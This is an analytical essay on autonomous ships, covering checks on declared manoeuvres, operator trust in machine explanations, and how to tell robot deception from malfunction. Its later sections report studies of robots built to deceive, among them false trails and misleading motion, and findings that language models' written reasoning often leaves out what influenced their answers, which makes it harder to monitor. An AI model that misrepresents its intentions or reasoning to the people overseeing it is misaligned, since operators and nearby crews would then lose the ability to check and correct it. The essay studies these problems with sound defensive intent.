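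A ship can also send its planned route over a data link, for other crews to see on their charts. This is the most precise kind of declaration and the easiest to check, because a crew can measure how far the ship strays from the route. However, a route for the whole voyage may not include a turn that the ship is about to make to avoid the crew's vessel. If the crew see a straight line on the chart, they can't tell whether the ship intends to hold course or hasn't updated its route. The VHF Data Exchange System could carry such routes, and its authentication should make it harder to send them under a false name. MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* reports that the regulations introducing the system should enter into force on 1 January 2028.

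### Testing a declared turn at six miles

How quickly a crew can check a declaration depends on the size of the promised manoeuvre. In this invented example, an autonomous ship and a crewed ship are 6 nautical miles apart and approaching head-on, each at 15 knots. They close at 30 knots, so they would meet in 12 minutes. The autonomous ship declares that it will turn 20 degrees to starboard.

At 15 knots a ship covers about 1,390 m in three minutes. After a 20-degree turn, its sideways shift is

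1,390 m × sin 20° = 475 m

If the turn itself takes a minute, the shift is nearer 400 m. The ships are then about 4.5 miles apart, and at that distance a one-degree error in radar bearing amounts to about 150 m, so the crew can confirm the turn with about nine minutes left. At night they may see it sooner, because the approaching ship's two masthead lights, which were in line, move apart. A 5-degree turn would shift the ship only about 120 m in three minutes, which could easily be radar error. This is a practical reason for the rule on large changes, and an example of legible motion at sea.

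Waiting for confirmation has a price. If the two ships have equal speeds and only one of them turns, they will pass each other at a distance of

distance apart when the ship turns × sin (half the angle of the turn)

The table uses this to show how far the crewed ship would have to turn to pass one nautical mile clear if the other ship held its course. It ignores the time the turn takes.

| Time left | Distance apart | Turn needed |
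|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 6 miles | 19° |
| 9 minutes | 4.5 miles | 26° |
| 6 minutes | 3 miles | 39° |
| 3 minutes | 1.5 miles | 84° |

Spending the first three minutes checking increases the necessary turn by only 7 degrees, but waiting from six minutes before the collision until three minutes before increases it by 45 degrees, and a large ship might not complete such a turn in time. The crew should therefore decide beforehand when they will stop waiting. If they haven't seen the declared turn after three minutes, they should act as if the autonomous ship won't make it.

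In a head-on meeting, though, the crew should turn to starboard without waiting, because the regulations require it whatever the other ship has declared. Turning early also makes the crew much less dependent on whether the declaration is true. If both ships turn 20 degrees to starboard, they pass about two miles apart. If the other ship holds its course, they still pass about one mile apart. The dangerous case is if the other ship turns 20 degrees to port, because both ships then move to the same side at the same rate and stay on a collision course. After three minutes, the crew would still have more than nine minutes to respond.

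The officer in the crossing can't protect herself in this way because she has to hold course at first, so choosing in advance the distance at which she will stop waiting is even more important. If she has to turn, under the regulations she must not turn to port for a ship on her port side if she can avoid it, since a late turn to starboard by that ship would bring the two together.

### Readable behaviour and negotiated exceptions

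An autonomous ship can be safe by its own calculations and still alarm people nearby. Thomas Porathe, a design professor at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), discusses this problem in *Your friendly and communicative MASS* (2021). Software may be able to handle more complicated situations than a person can and project them further ahead. It might therefore turn to avoid a conflict half an hour away, baffling mariners who haven't foreseen it. Porathe argues that designers should aim for manoeuvres that seem natural to people on conventional ships, fishing boats and small leisure craft. He suggests electronic, visual and regulatory ways to make autonomous ships easier to understand. Hodne and Skåden credit him with proposals for sharing planned routes and for superstructure lights that show a ship's status and intentions.

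These proposals would help most in situations that the regulations don't settle. But ships that can easily exchange intentions can also agree to depart from the regulations. Two ships that meet head-on might arrange to pass starboard to starboard because it saves one of them a detour. A third ship that missed the exchange would expect both to turn to starboard, and might steer into the water that one of them is about to enter. The more common such arrangements became, the less reliably other ships could use the regulations to predict what a ship would do. Officers might also start to wait for an agreement where they would once have given way.

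Crews already depart from the collision regulations (COLREGs) without telling anyone, and a departure that a ship declares is at least easier to predict. Hodne and Skåden cite a study by Rutledal, Relling and Resnes (2020) of ferries outside Ålesund in Norway, which found that a significant number of evasive manoeuvres went against the COLREGs to avoid possible collision situations. Some ships give way to larger ones even when they have the right to proceed. Rule 2 allows departures in special circumstances, including the limitations of the vessels involved (*COLREG*, 2026).

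Fixed numerical limits would make software more predictable but leave less room for such judgement. In a legal thesis on autonomous ships, Movaghar (2023) argues for keeping the regulations qualitative while amending certain parts.

The objection seems strongest against private bargains. It seems much weaker against declarations that every ship nearby receives and that only settle details the regulations leave open, such as when a ship will turn and by how much. An officer can likewise accept a declaration that agrees with the regulations as a forecast to check, but she should not rely on one that departs from them until she sees the ship make the movement.

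### How navigators react to unmanned and unpredictable ships

Few crews have met an autonomous ship, so most of the evidence comes from simulators. *Decision-making while interacting with unmanned vessels* reports an experiment with 73 naval academy students and 37 professional mariners. Each participant saw six encounters covered by a clear collision rule and stated when and how they would change course or speed. The other vessel was randomly presented as manned, unmanned or unidentified. In another stage, 33 participants instead played a simulator game that recorded their reaction times and changes of course and speed.

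Participants knew little about autonomous ships but had a very positive opinion of them. Even so, they reacted differently to autonomous and conventional ships in the same situation, and the differences were greater among people with less training. The simulator gave clearer evidence of this than the questionnaire, particularly for unidentified vessels. Since the encounters were otherwise the same, the label alone must have changed what people did. This complicates proposals to mark autonomous ships, because a mark would remove uncertainty about the type of ship but might also lead crews to act differently from what its software predicts. Two thirds of the main sample were students, and a game carries no risk of a real collision, so the size of the effect at sea is unknown.

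In *Navigator Responses to Safety Challenges in Autonomous Maritime Systems*, Baldvinsson studied seven experienced navigators in a realistic simulator, measuring their manoeuvres, eye movements and perceived workload, and interviewed them afterwards. All seven thought the other vessel was breaking the rules. They generally had little trust in it and found it harder to keep track of the situation. One participant used VHF radio, and Baldvinsson suggests that the outcome of such a call may affect how predictable a vessel seems, but one case isn't enough to tell whether calling helps.

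Participants who spent more time actively manoeuvring tended to report less effort (r = −0.54, p = 0.045). With seven people, a correlation of that size would have a p-value of about 0.2. The reported p-value fits 14 observations, presumably two per navigator, which are not independent. The interviews are therefore more useful than the statistics. They show that experienced navigators quickly lose trust in a ship that doesn't behave as the rules lead them to expect, but not whether they would correctly trust a ship that does.

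Working seafarers are more sceptical than the participants in the first experiment. Asbjørn Lein Aalberg and Trond Kongsvik analysed open-ended answers from 1,009 captains and mates on Norwegian ships and identified 12 concerns, which NTNU's *Why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* lists. Most are about working on such ships, including reliability, manual override, emergencies and the loss of seafarers' own skills. One is about how the ships cope with outside conditions and other traffic. A respondent did not want to meet an autonomous ship in waves over four metres if it ignored the bad-weather route that other ships take.

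That worry is about local practice, which the collision regulations don't include. A ship could obey every rule and still turn up where no experienced seafarer would expect it. The survey is large, but it measures seafarers' fears rather than how often the technology fails. Opinions in the experiment may have been more positive because many participants were students, or because it asked different questions.

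### Ships that turn to reduce their own uncertainty

An autonomous ship also has to predict what the officer will do. Most planning software estimates where the other ship is going and then chooses a safe course. Jeong and colleagues designed a planner that also chooses manoeuvres for the information they provide.

The planner tracks how the direction to the other vessel changes. If the direction stays the same as the vessels approach, they will collide. If it swings anticlockwise, the other vessel will pass on the left, and if clockwise, on the right. A neural network, trained on 37,345 examples from real AIS data and added synthetic data, estimates the probability p of a pass on the left. The planner measures the remaining uncertainty as entropy:

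entropy = −p × log p − (1 − p) × log (1 − p)

The entropy is 1 bit when both sides are equally likely and about 0.47 bits when one side has a probability of 90%. For each available course and speed, the planner calculates the expected entropy afterwards. A manoeuvre that raises one side's probability from 50% to 90% reduces the entropy by about 0.53 bits. The planner weighs this reduction against safety and progress towards the destination.

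In the paper's main illustration, a vessel approaches from the left of an autonomous craft that should keep its course and speed. A conventional planner predicts that the vessel will pass on the left, so it holds course and detects too late that the vessel is crossing ahead. The new planner turns early, before the other vessel's intention is clear. Jeong and colleagues tested their method in 2,400 simulated runs with cooperative and uncooperative vessels, in a reconstruction of a real accident, and on a real craft at sea. They report that it avoided collisions in real time. The planner used only ten seconds of tracking data, a length chosen to suit the size of their craft, and a cargo ship would presumably need far more.

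To predict the entropy after each possible turn, the planner adds random errors to the other vessel's observed course and speed and calculates on which side it would pass. A large turn scores well mainly because the vessel would then pass on the same side despite the errors. Such a turn settles how the vessels will pass whatever the other crew had in mind, so it doesn't quite uncover a hidden plan.

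Such software creates a new ambiguity for the officer, because a stand-on ship that turns early appears either to have misread the regulations or to be giving way. Jeong and colleagues defend the turn as good seamanship, and it may well be safer. But even if the turn reduces the software's uncertainty, it can increase the officer's unless it is large, early and clearly away from her ship.

### What the MASS Code requires

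IMO's voluntary *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, in effect since 1 July 2026, does little to close this gap. It states that autonomous ships have no privilege over conventional ones and should comply with the COLREGs, so the whistle signals and lights those rules require still apply. Decisions to change course or speed should be timely, and avoiding one collision should not create another intolerable risk. However, none of the Code's 24 chapters expressly requires an autonomous ship to tell nearby ships what it will do next.

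Its provisions on information mostly concern the people who run the ship. If the ship can no longer operate within its defined limits, it should enter a "fallback state", a response planned in advance. It should be able to notify any crew aboard and its remote operators when this happens, but the provision does not mention other ships. The navigation system should alert the master if it needs to deviate from the voyage plan. Remote control stations should be able to communicate through the ship, so an officer who calls the ship may reach a person ashore.

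Under the MASS Code, a human master must be responsible for the ship and have the means to intervene. Morgan (2026), in *IMO Adopts MASS Code*, calls this a hard condition, but for now it binds only ships whose governments choose to apply the Code. The Code's rules on records may do more to keep declared intentions honest. Ships should keep data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions, and remote centres should keep what they send and receive in tamper-proof storage. Investigators could then compare a declared intention with the plan the software was following. That gives operators a reason to keep the two consistent, but the comparison comes too late to help an officer who has 12 minutes to decide.

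IMO's Maritime Safety Committee is due to take the next decisions when it meets in December 2026. IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee (14 to 18 December 2026)* (2026) does not list the MASS Code among the amendments for adoption. MarineLink reports that the committee is due to re-establish a working group to develop a framework for gathering experience with the voluntary Code. Governments plan to use that experience when they develop the mandatory version in 2028, and they could add a duty to declare intentions then.

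## Judging a machine's explanation of its own plan

The officer on the crossing ship can judge the autonomous ship only by its messages and movements. An operator supervising that ship from a control room on shore can also read the software's plan, the reasons for it and its confidence level. The ship and its operator work toward the same goal, so deliberate deception is unlikely. But the operator still has to accept or reject each plan, and a convincing explanation can make a bad plan harder to reject.

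### Three levels of transparency

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) defines transparency as how well an interface helps an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. Its model, usually shortened to SAT, has three levels borrowed from a theory of situation awareness in which a person first perceives the parts of a situation, then understands what they mean together, and then projects what will happen next. The examples below are invented.

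| Level | What the interface shows | Example from the autonomous ship |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goal and proposed action | Turn 30° to starboard at 02:14 and pass astern of the crossing ship |
| 2 | Reasoning and constraints | The other ship is to starboard, so this ship must give way, and slowing down would take too long |
| 3 | Projected outcome and uncertainty | Passing distance 0.8 miles, or 0.5 if the other ship slows by 3 knots |

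The operator can check the first level at 02:14 and the third a few minutes later. The second is the hardest to check, because he can see whether the ship turns but not why.

In the original theory, each level of awareness builds on the one before, but in the SAT model the levels are separate and an interface can leave one out. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome. This seems sensible, but Bhaskara (2017) noted in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* that nobody had tested it.

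Chen and colleagues do not expect transparency always to raise trust. If an interface shows that an agent is unreliable, operators should trust the agent less. The goal is for operators to accept right recommendations and override wrong ones. An operator can also override a wrong recommendation but replace it with another bad plan. The main experiments on the model provide little evidence about this mistake because they gave people only two plans to choose from.

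### Choosing between two plans

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) asked participants to command a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered a second. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight, the recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. Participants read such messages before each mission, so they could catch a wrong recommendation by checking it against them.

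The most basic interface showed only the plans. The second added the agent's reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and coverage, in text and a diagram. The third also showed what the agent was unsure of, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. The first two columns of results below come from Bhaskara's review, and the last follows from them.

| What the interface showed | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected | All missions decided correctly |
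|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | about 76% | about 55% | about 68% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | about 80% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | about 86% |

Participants who saw only the plans did little better than if they had accepted every recommendation, which would have been right in 62.5% of missions. Seeing the machine's reasons helped them about equally with right and wrong recommendations. The notes on uncertainty helped almost entirely with wrong ones, perhaps because they showed participants where to look for a problem. Giving participants this extra information did not increase their workload or response time.

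These results are encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. The agent was wrong so often that participants had good reason to check it. The information it gave to support its recommendations was always accurate, even when the recommendations were wrong. Each participant also saw only three wrong recommendations at each level, so the experiment can't show much about any one person's ability to catch them.

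### When explanations make people agree

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), participants judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Together, person and system were no more accurate than when the system showed only its answer and its confidence.

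Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, found a milder version of the same problem with unmanned vehicles. They had 131 students complete 200 missions each, half with low transparency and half with high. A decision aid recommended one of two vehicles and was right 75% of the time. With high transparency, graphs showed how the aid had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account.

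Among the 64 students who saw no confidence ratings, high transparency raised the acceptance of right recommendations from 85% to 91%. The rejection of wrong ones hardly moved, from 72% to 73%. Tatasciore and colleagues separate two causes with measures from signal detection theory:

discrimination = z(share of right recommendations accepted) − z(share of wrong recommendations accepted)

bias = −½ × [z(share of right recommendations accepted) + z(share of wrong recommendations accepted)]

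Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, and a negative bias means the students tended to agree with the aid. Discrimination improved from 1.79 to 2.18, but bias moved from −0.23 to −0.40. The two changes cancelled out for wrong recommendations. A rough calculation from the group averages suggests that if bias had stayed the same, the students would have rejected about 77% of the wrong recommendations.

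If believing a falsehood and doubting a truth are equally bad, the extra agreement helps slightly, because most recommendations are right. In the officer's crossing, where believing a falsehood is 50 times worse than doubting a truth, it would be a serious problem.

The advice was also less useful than its 75% reliability might suggest. In practice trials without the aid, the students chose the right vehicle about 83% of the time. They did about equally well with the low-transparency aid and chose correctly 86% to 87% of the time with the high-transparency one. The comparison is rough because the practice came first and included only 20 trials, but it suggests that advice without reasons mostly saved time.

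The graphs always showed the aid's real calculation, including its mistakes. If the aid had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, the graph lacked the rain symbol, and a student could notice this by comparing the graph with the map. Yet the students accepted more than a quarter of the wrong recommendations. They also decided about a second faster with the graphs and rated their workload lower. Perhaps some of them used the graphs to avoid the work of checking.

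Extra information can undo the benefit of an explanation. Bhaskara describes an experiment by Wright and others in which software recommended route changes to people guiding a convoy. When it gave a reason, such as dense fog, people accepted fewer wrong recommendations. When it also stated how old that information was, this improvement disappeared. The added detail seems to have left people unsure what to make of the reason, even though it should have been useful. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* examines a possible remedy, letting operators choose the level of transparency for each decision.

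Most of the evidence still favours explanations. The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* includes several experiments in which transparency helped people accept right proposals and reject wrong ones. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* also reports that transparency usually helps, but cites studies with no benefit and one in which people used advice less accurately because they agreed with it too readily.

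The findings may differ because participants had to do different things to catch a mistake. Mercado's participants could compare a recommendation with messages that the agent had not properly taken into account, whereas the students in the 2024 experiment had to check the aid's arithmetic. People's expectations also matter. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Gegoff and others in which participants knew in advance how reliable the aid was. Transparency helped them reject wrong recommendations from a less reliable aid but not from a highly reliable one, probably because they did not look closely at the highly reliable aid's reasons.

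### What a confidence display adds

The other 67 students in the 2024 experiment also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They learned during training that these labels meant a 90% and a 60% chance of being right, and the labels were accurate. In each block of 100 missions, the aid was right in 45 of the 50 that it marked "highly confident" and in 30 of the 50 that it marked "somewhat confident".

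These labels were informative. The aid labeled 60% of its right recommendations and 20% of its wrong ones "highly confident", a likelihood ratio of 3. That label raises the odds that a recommendation is right from 3:1 to 9:1. "Somewhat confident" has a ratio of one half and lowers the odds to 1.5:1.

The students rejected 74% of wrong recommendations when the aid was labelled somewhat confident, but only 64% when it was labelled highly confident. They also accepted fewer right recommendations when its confidence was lower. Overall, Tatasciore and colleagues found no benefit from showing confidence. The labels changed how readily the students agreed, but did not make them better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

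Tatasciore and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots used a system that gave advice about ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw the system's current confidence were less likely to follow its advice blindly than those who knew only its overall reliability. But many disagreed with any low-confidence advice, even though it was sometimes right.

An operator should therefore respond to low confidence by looking more closely, not by doing the opposite of what the software recommends. He also needs to know whether the confidence figure is accurate, which the experimenters guaranteed for their students. He can check past records to see how often the software was right when it reported 90% confidence.

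### What navigators make of advice

Nineteen Swedish navigators, seven of them final-year students, tried a collision-avoidance system called Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM) in a ship simulator. AIM suggests changes of course or speed and animates how the traffic will then develop. The navigators valued this animation most. It is a third-level projection in the SAT model. However, the animation assumes that every other ship will keep its course and speed, so it would mislead an operator when another ship is about to turn.

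The navigators wanted to know how and why AIM had arrived at its suggestions, and several called it a black box. Without being given reasons, they judged it by whether it agreed with them. They soon dismissed it if its first suggestions differed from their own plans, but were more tolerant of later differences if the first suggestions matched.

Agreement of this kind is weak evidence that the system is good. The scenarios had three ships, calm weather and good visibility, and the collision rules mostly settled what to do, so even a mediocre system would usually have agreed with a competent navigator. Users who come to trust a system in easy encounters could then accept its mistake in a hard one. The trial relied on interviews and observation, so it doesn't show how often navigators accepted wrong advice.

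Jirak and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, surveyed 66 seafarers and nautical students, about half of them captains or officers of the watch. Respondents looked at images of two collision-avoidance situations and said what they would do. They then saw the same images with an assistant's decision and scores for how much speed and rudder had influenced it. Most found the assistant easy to understand, and their trust was about the same in a simple encounter as in dense traffic. They rarely changed their own decision after seeing the assistant's advice.

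That is weak evidence of healthy independence, because most respondents had already chosen correctly, so they had little reason to change their minds, and the assistant never gave them wrong advice to reject. In their comments, they worried about faulty sensors, false satellite positions and junior officers who stop thinking for themselves, which suggests what a harder test should include.

Research on how autonomous ships explain their decisions has grown quickly but has not filled this gap. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies on autonomous ships, but less is known about explanations than that number suggests, because the search also covered situation awareness, interfaces and remote operators in general. The review recommends displays that trace each decision to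 the collision-avoidance rule behind it, and a system that adjusts the amount of explanation to suit the operator's current state. *Decision Transparency for enhanced human-machine collaboration for autonomous ships* (Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset) describes the usefulness of such explanations in real operations as an open question.

In *Potential of explanations in enhancing trust*, Ranjan, Kulkarni and Musharraf reviewed 25 studies of autonomous vehicles and found that explanations generally raised trust, though not always significantly, and consistently improved understanding. However, a study that measures only trust can't show whether an explanation informed people or merely reassured them.

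### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it seems reasonable to its reader, and faithful if it describes what actually produced the action. The graphs in the 2024 experiment were faithful because they showed the calculation the aid used. The influence scores in the maritime survey could be plausible at most, because Jirak and colleagues drew the images themselves to match the correct decision, and no working system had made that decision.

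Suppose the autonomous ship turns to starboard because its camera software has mistaken a patch of sunlight for a buoy. A separate program then reports that the ship is giving way to a vessel on its starboard side. There is such a vessel, and the collision rules do require the turn, so the operator is satisfied and doesn't realize that the ship may swerve at the next patch of sunlight.

A faithful explanation would have mentioned a buoy. The operator would have found that implausible, because his chart and cameras showed no buoy there, and would have discovered the fault. Designers who choose the explanations that people find most satisfying could therefore remove the most useful ones.

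A plausible explanation alone is poor evidence that a plan is good. If a machine can justify a bad plan as sensibly as a good one, its justification has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it should barely change a reader's confidence in the plan. The explanation is informative only if it would have been different had the plan been bad.

### Partners built on language models

When software makes decisions by adding up scores, designers can display the calculation itself. A language model makes decisions through billions of numerical operations that nobody can read directly, but it can describe its reasons in fluent text. Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This text may not accurately show how the model reached its answer, though readers are easily inclined to assume it does.

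In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested whether two models' written reasoning disclosed what had influenced their answers. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was present, they took this as evidence that the hint had influenced it and checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so a more detailed explanation is not necessarily more faithful.

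Both models date from early 2025, and their successors may behave differently. Answering exam questions is also very different from steering a ship. But newer models are not necessarily easier to check. OpenAI reported in *Safety overview: GPT‑6 Astra* (September 2026) that its model's reasoning was harder to monitor.

A ship or robot's explanation may also be wrong because its language model only describes decisions that a separate navigation program has made. Such a model could report its own reasoning perfectly and still be wrong about why the ship turned. The operator should ask which program chose the action and what information the language model received from it.

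### Checks an operator can make

The quickest check is to ask for a prediction that could fail. "I am turning to keep a safe distance" fits almost any turn, so the operator can ask for the expected distance, the time of closest approach and when the ship will return to its old course. The most useful predictions are those that would probably be wrong if the explanation were wrong. In the sunlight example, a ship giving way should return to its course once the other vessel is clear, whereas a ship avoiding a buoy should return once it has passed the supposed buoy. If those times are ten minutes apart, the operator can tell which reason fits by when the ship turns back.

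He can also change an input that is decisive according to the explanation. He should do this in a copy of the planning software, not on the ship at sea. If the explanation gives a crossing vessel as the reason for a turn, he can remove that vessel from the copy and run the planning again. If the new plan still includes the turn, the vessel was not necessary for the decision.

That doesn't quite prove the explanation false, because there may have been two good reasons to turn. To find out, the operator should remove each reason separately and then both together. He should also change something the explanation leaves out, such as the sunlight in the camera image. The experiment with hints did this by varying an influence that the models' explanations often left out.

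Language models can give different answers to the same question, so a single changed answer may be due to chance. Suppose a model says it recommends a turn because of a crossing vessel. If it recommends the turn in nine of ten runs with the vessel present and two of ten without it, the vessel clearly affects the recommendation. If it still recommends the turn in eight of ten runs without the vessel, the stated cause is probably wrong.

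After the action, the operator can compare the stated plan with the action log, which should show the rudder and engine commands, the route the planner was following, and the time of each. The operator should check that the software gave its explanation before it acted, since a program can easily fit a reason to a past action. The log should also come from the control system, because a log written by the language model is only a second statement from the same source. The records that ships keep under the MASS Code would be suitable if they also include the explanation.

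A mismatch between the plan and the log is strong evidence that the explanation was wrong or out of date. A match shows that the ship did what it declared, but not that it did so for the stated reason. In the sunlight example, the log would show a turn to starboard at the declared time, as it would if the ship had been giving way.

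## Telling deception from malfunction

When an action log contradicts what a machine declared, the operator knows that the declaration was false, but not why. The officer on the other ship can't see the log. During the crossing she hardly needs to know the reason, because she should keep clear of any ship that isn't doing what it declared. The reason matters afterwards, when someone has to decide whether to repair the ship or distrust whoever sent it.

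### What makes a false signal deceptive

Philosophers usually define deception partly by what the deceiver believes and intends. Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, finds this awkward for robots, because their apparent beliefs and intentions are among the things critics accuse them of faking. He says a robot deceives when it sends a signal that violates people's normal expectations of such signals, and this serves an ulterior end, the robot's own or someone else's. The signal is usually false but doesn't have to be. Danaher cites the robot ethicists Isaac and Bridewell on paltering, which means distracting someone with an irrelevant truth. If the officer asks whether the ship will pass astern and it answers that its sensors have tracked her vessel for ten minutes, the answer may be accurate and still leave her with a false belief.

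Some definitions of deception don't require intention. *Acting Deceptively* (Wagner and Arkin, 2011) uses one from biology, in which deception is a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator. This includes a grasshopper whose colouring makes it look like moss and rock. *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2021) focuses on the person deceived and argues that a robot can create false beliefs without anybody intending it. That approach makes sense for preventing harm, since people who overestimate a robot are at risk however the mistake arose. It is less useful to the officer, because it doesn't distinguish a stuck transmitter from a smuggler's lie.

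If deception instead means choosing a signal to produce a false belief, someone or something must choose it. Esposito, Rossi and colleagues hold in *RoboLeaks* that robots cannot deceive in the human sense, but that people can program them to mislead, which would make the designers the deceivers. Danaher agrees that the ulterior motive often belongs to designers or manufacturers, but he thinks a sophisticated robot could learn to deceive as a means to some other goal. He recommends asking whose motives a robot's signals serve, which he calls the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the play in which one man woos a woman with letters that another man wrote.

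An experiment by Floreano and colleagues, which Wagner and Arkin describe, shows how hard it can be to tell deception from malfunction. The researchers let colonies of robots evolve their own signals. Genetically similar robots evolved cooperative signals. When the robots were dissimilar and selection acted on individuals, they evolved signals that indicated food where there was none. No designer had chosen those signals, and such simple robots hardly intended anything. But the signals weren't malfunctions either, because selection favoured them for benefiting the sender.

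This suggests a criterion that doesn't depend on a machine's mental states. A false signal is deceptive if it occurs because it benefits the sender, whether through a designer's decision, training or selection. A malfunction occurs whether or not it benefits the sender. Most of the practical signs of deception follow from this difference.

The criterion also gives an answer to a puzzle in *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, a forum post about predators that copy the mating signals of their prey. Once the prey have adapted, mates and predators are equally likely to send the signal (a likelihood ratio of 1), so it no longer misleads the prey. Some authors conclude that it is no longer deceptive. But the predator still sends it because it benefits from doing so, and the prey have lost a useful signal. Similarly, crews who had learned to ignore every "I will pass astern" would no longer be misled by false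 declarations, but they would also lose the use of true ones.

### Types of robot deception

Shim and Arkin, as Esposito and colleagues explain, classify robot deception into eight types by its target (human or not), its beneficiary (the deceiver or someone else) and its method (the robot's physical form or its behaviour). A false text to the officer would be deception of a human, for the sender's benefit, through behaviour. A robot's comforting lie to a frightened patient differs only in that it benefits the patient. This makes the lie harder to detect, because an investigator who looks for a benefit to the robot won't find one.

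Danaher classifies deception by what the signal misrepresents. The examples here are invented.

| Type | What the signal misrepresents | Example at sea |
|---|---|---|
| External state | Something in the world outside the machine | The ship reports a fishing boat that doesn't exist, so that the officer will turn |
| Hidden state | A capacity or state that the machine has and conceals | The ship presents itself as an ordinary freighter while it records naval radio traffic |
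| Superficial state | A capacity or state that the machine lacks | The ship claims to have detected her, although its sensors are off |

Danaher argues that superficial state deception is usually not deception. People can judge each other's feelings and intentions only by behaviour, so he thinks they should judge a robot's the same way. A robot that consistently acts as if it cares about someone has not deceived them merely by being a robot. But if its signals conflict with its other behaviour, they may be deceptive.

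Esposito and colleagues report Sætra's objection that the two types of deception, faking an internal state and hiding one, can't be separated because people infer hidden states from surface cues. False declarations of intention support his argument. A ship that transmits "I will pass astern" while its software plans to cross ahead both claims a plan it lacks and conceals the one it has.

### A robot that left a false trail

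Wagner and Arkin wanted a robot to work out for itself when deception was worthwhile. They had it check whether its results depended on what the other party did and whether the two parties' interests conflicted. Among standard situations from game theory, a purely competitive game and the prisoner's dilemma met both conditions, but a cooperative game did not. Of 1,000 situations with random payoffs, 19.1% met both.

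A merchant ship whose operator wants to avoid a collision as much as the officer does fails the second condition, but a smuggler who needs her to look elsewhere meets both.

In the physical experiment, one small wheeled robot hid in one of three places and another searched a single place. Coloured markers stood along the routes, and the hider tried to leave a pattern of fallen markers that pointed to the wrong place. The hider escaped in 15 of 20 trials (75%), slightly more than the two-thirds expected if the seeker had searched at random. Random search would produce 15 or more escapes in 20 trials about 30% of the time.

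The results of individual trials are better evidence. The hider malfunctioned and produced the wrong pattern in seven trials, including all five in which it failed to deceive the seeker. In three of the seven, it knocked over a marker that gave away its position. In the other 13 trials, it laid the false trail as planned and the seeker went to the wrong place every time. A random search would go wrong 13 times in a row only about once in 200 attempts. The robot was trying to deceive even when it malfunctioned, so an error that hurts the sender doesn't prove that the sender is honest.

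Wagner and Arkin also ran simulations in which the hider could learn which sensors the seeker had. The hider's success rate rose from 78% with no such knowledge to 95% with full knowledge. Seekers without sensors did no worse than chance, while those with more sensors were generally easier to fool, because the hider could falsify heat, sound and tracks. Extra channels protect a receiver only if the sender can't control them. However, these seekers were easy opponents because they trusted the signals and did not learn from earlier games.

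### How people react to misleading machines

People can learn to see through a robot's misleading movements. *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception* (Ayub, Morales and Banerjee, 2019) describes experiments in which Dragan and colleagues reversed their work on legible motion and had a robot arm conceal which of two targets it was heading for. The movements fooled people the first time but not after repeated viewing. Ayub and colleagues suspected that varying the movements would keep fooling people. They showed 60 students a simulated robot 20 times each, and report that movements chosen in light of earlier ones misled the students more than randomly selected movements did.

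They also found that a direct, honest path could mislead people who had already seen deceptive ones, because the deception had made honest movement less informative. However, Ayub and colleagues counted uncertainty as deception, even though someone who is unsure where a robot is going does not yet have a false belief. The students also lost nothing by guessing wrong.

Whether people see a false signal as deliberate seems to depend on how the machine sends it. In *No Fair!!*, Short, Hart and colleagues (2010) had people play rock-paper-scissors with a robot that sometimes cheated to win, either by announcing the wrong winner or by changing its hand gesture after seeing the other player's. According to Esposito and colleagues' summary, people tended to see the false announcement as unintentional and the changed gesture as deliberate.

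If this carries over to traffic, people will be too ready to excuse a false text as a glitch and to see malice in a sudden swerve. A game against one robot is weak evidence that it will, but the possible error is worth guarding against because a message is much easier to falsify than a movement.

Deception can also please people while lowering their trust. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025) built a robot arm that imitates street vendors who keep snatching the cone away from the customer. The 90 people in the analysis received a toy cone in a straightforward handover and in one with five tricks, in random order and without warning about the tricks. They found the tricks more enjoyable and engaging, but rated the robot as less reliable, transparent, benevolent and safe when it used them.

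Kim and colleagues used a measure of effect size on which 0.14 counts as large. The effect sizes were 0.50 for the falls in both reliability and perceived safety, and 0.45 for the rise in pleasure. Ratings of the robot's competence rose slightly (0.06). Perceived safety did not differ significantly between people who grabbed the cone and those who didn't, and the length of the tricks made no clear difference either. Each person encountered the tricks only once, in a laboratory, so the study can't show whether trust would recover or fall further. Kim and colleagues conclude that such tricks may suit entertainment but not health care, industrial work or transport.

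### Signs that distinguish a lie from a fault

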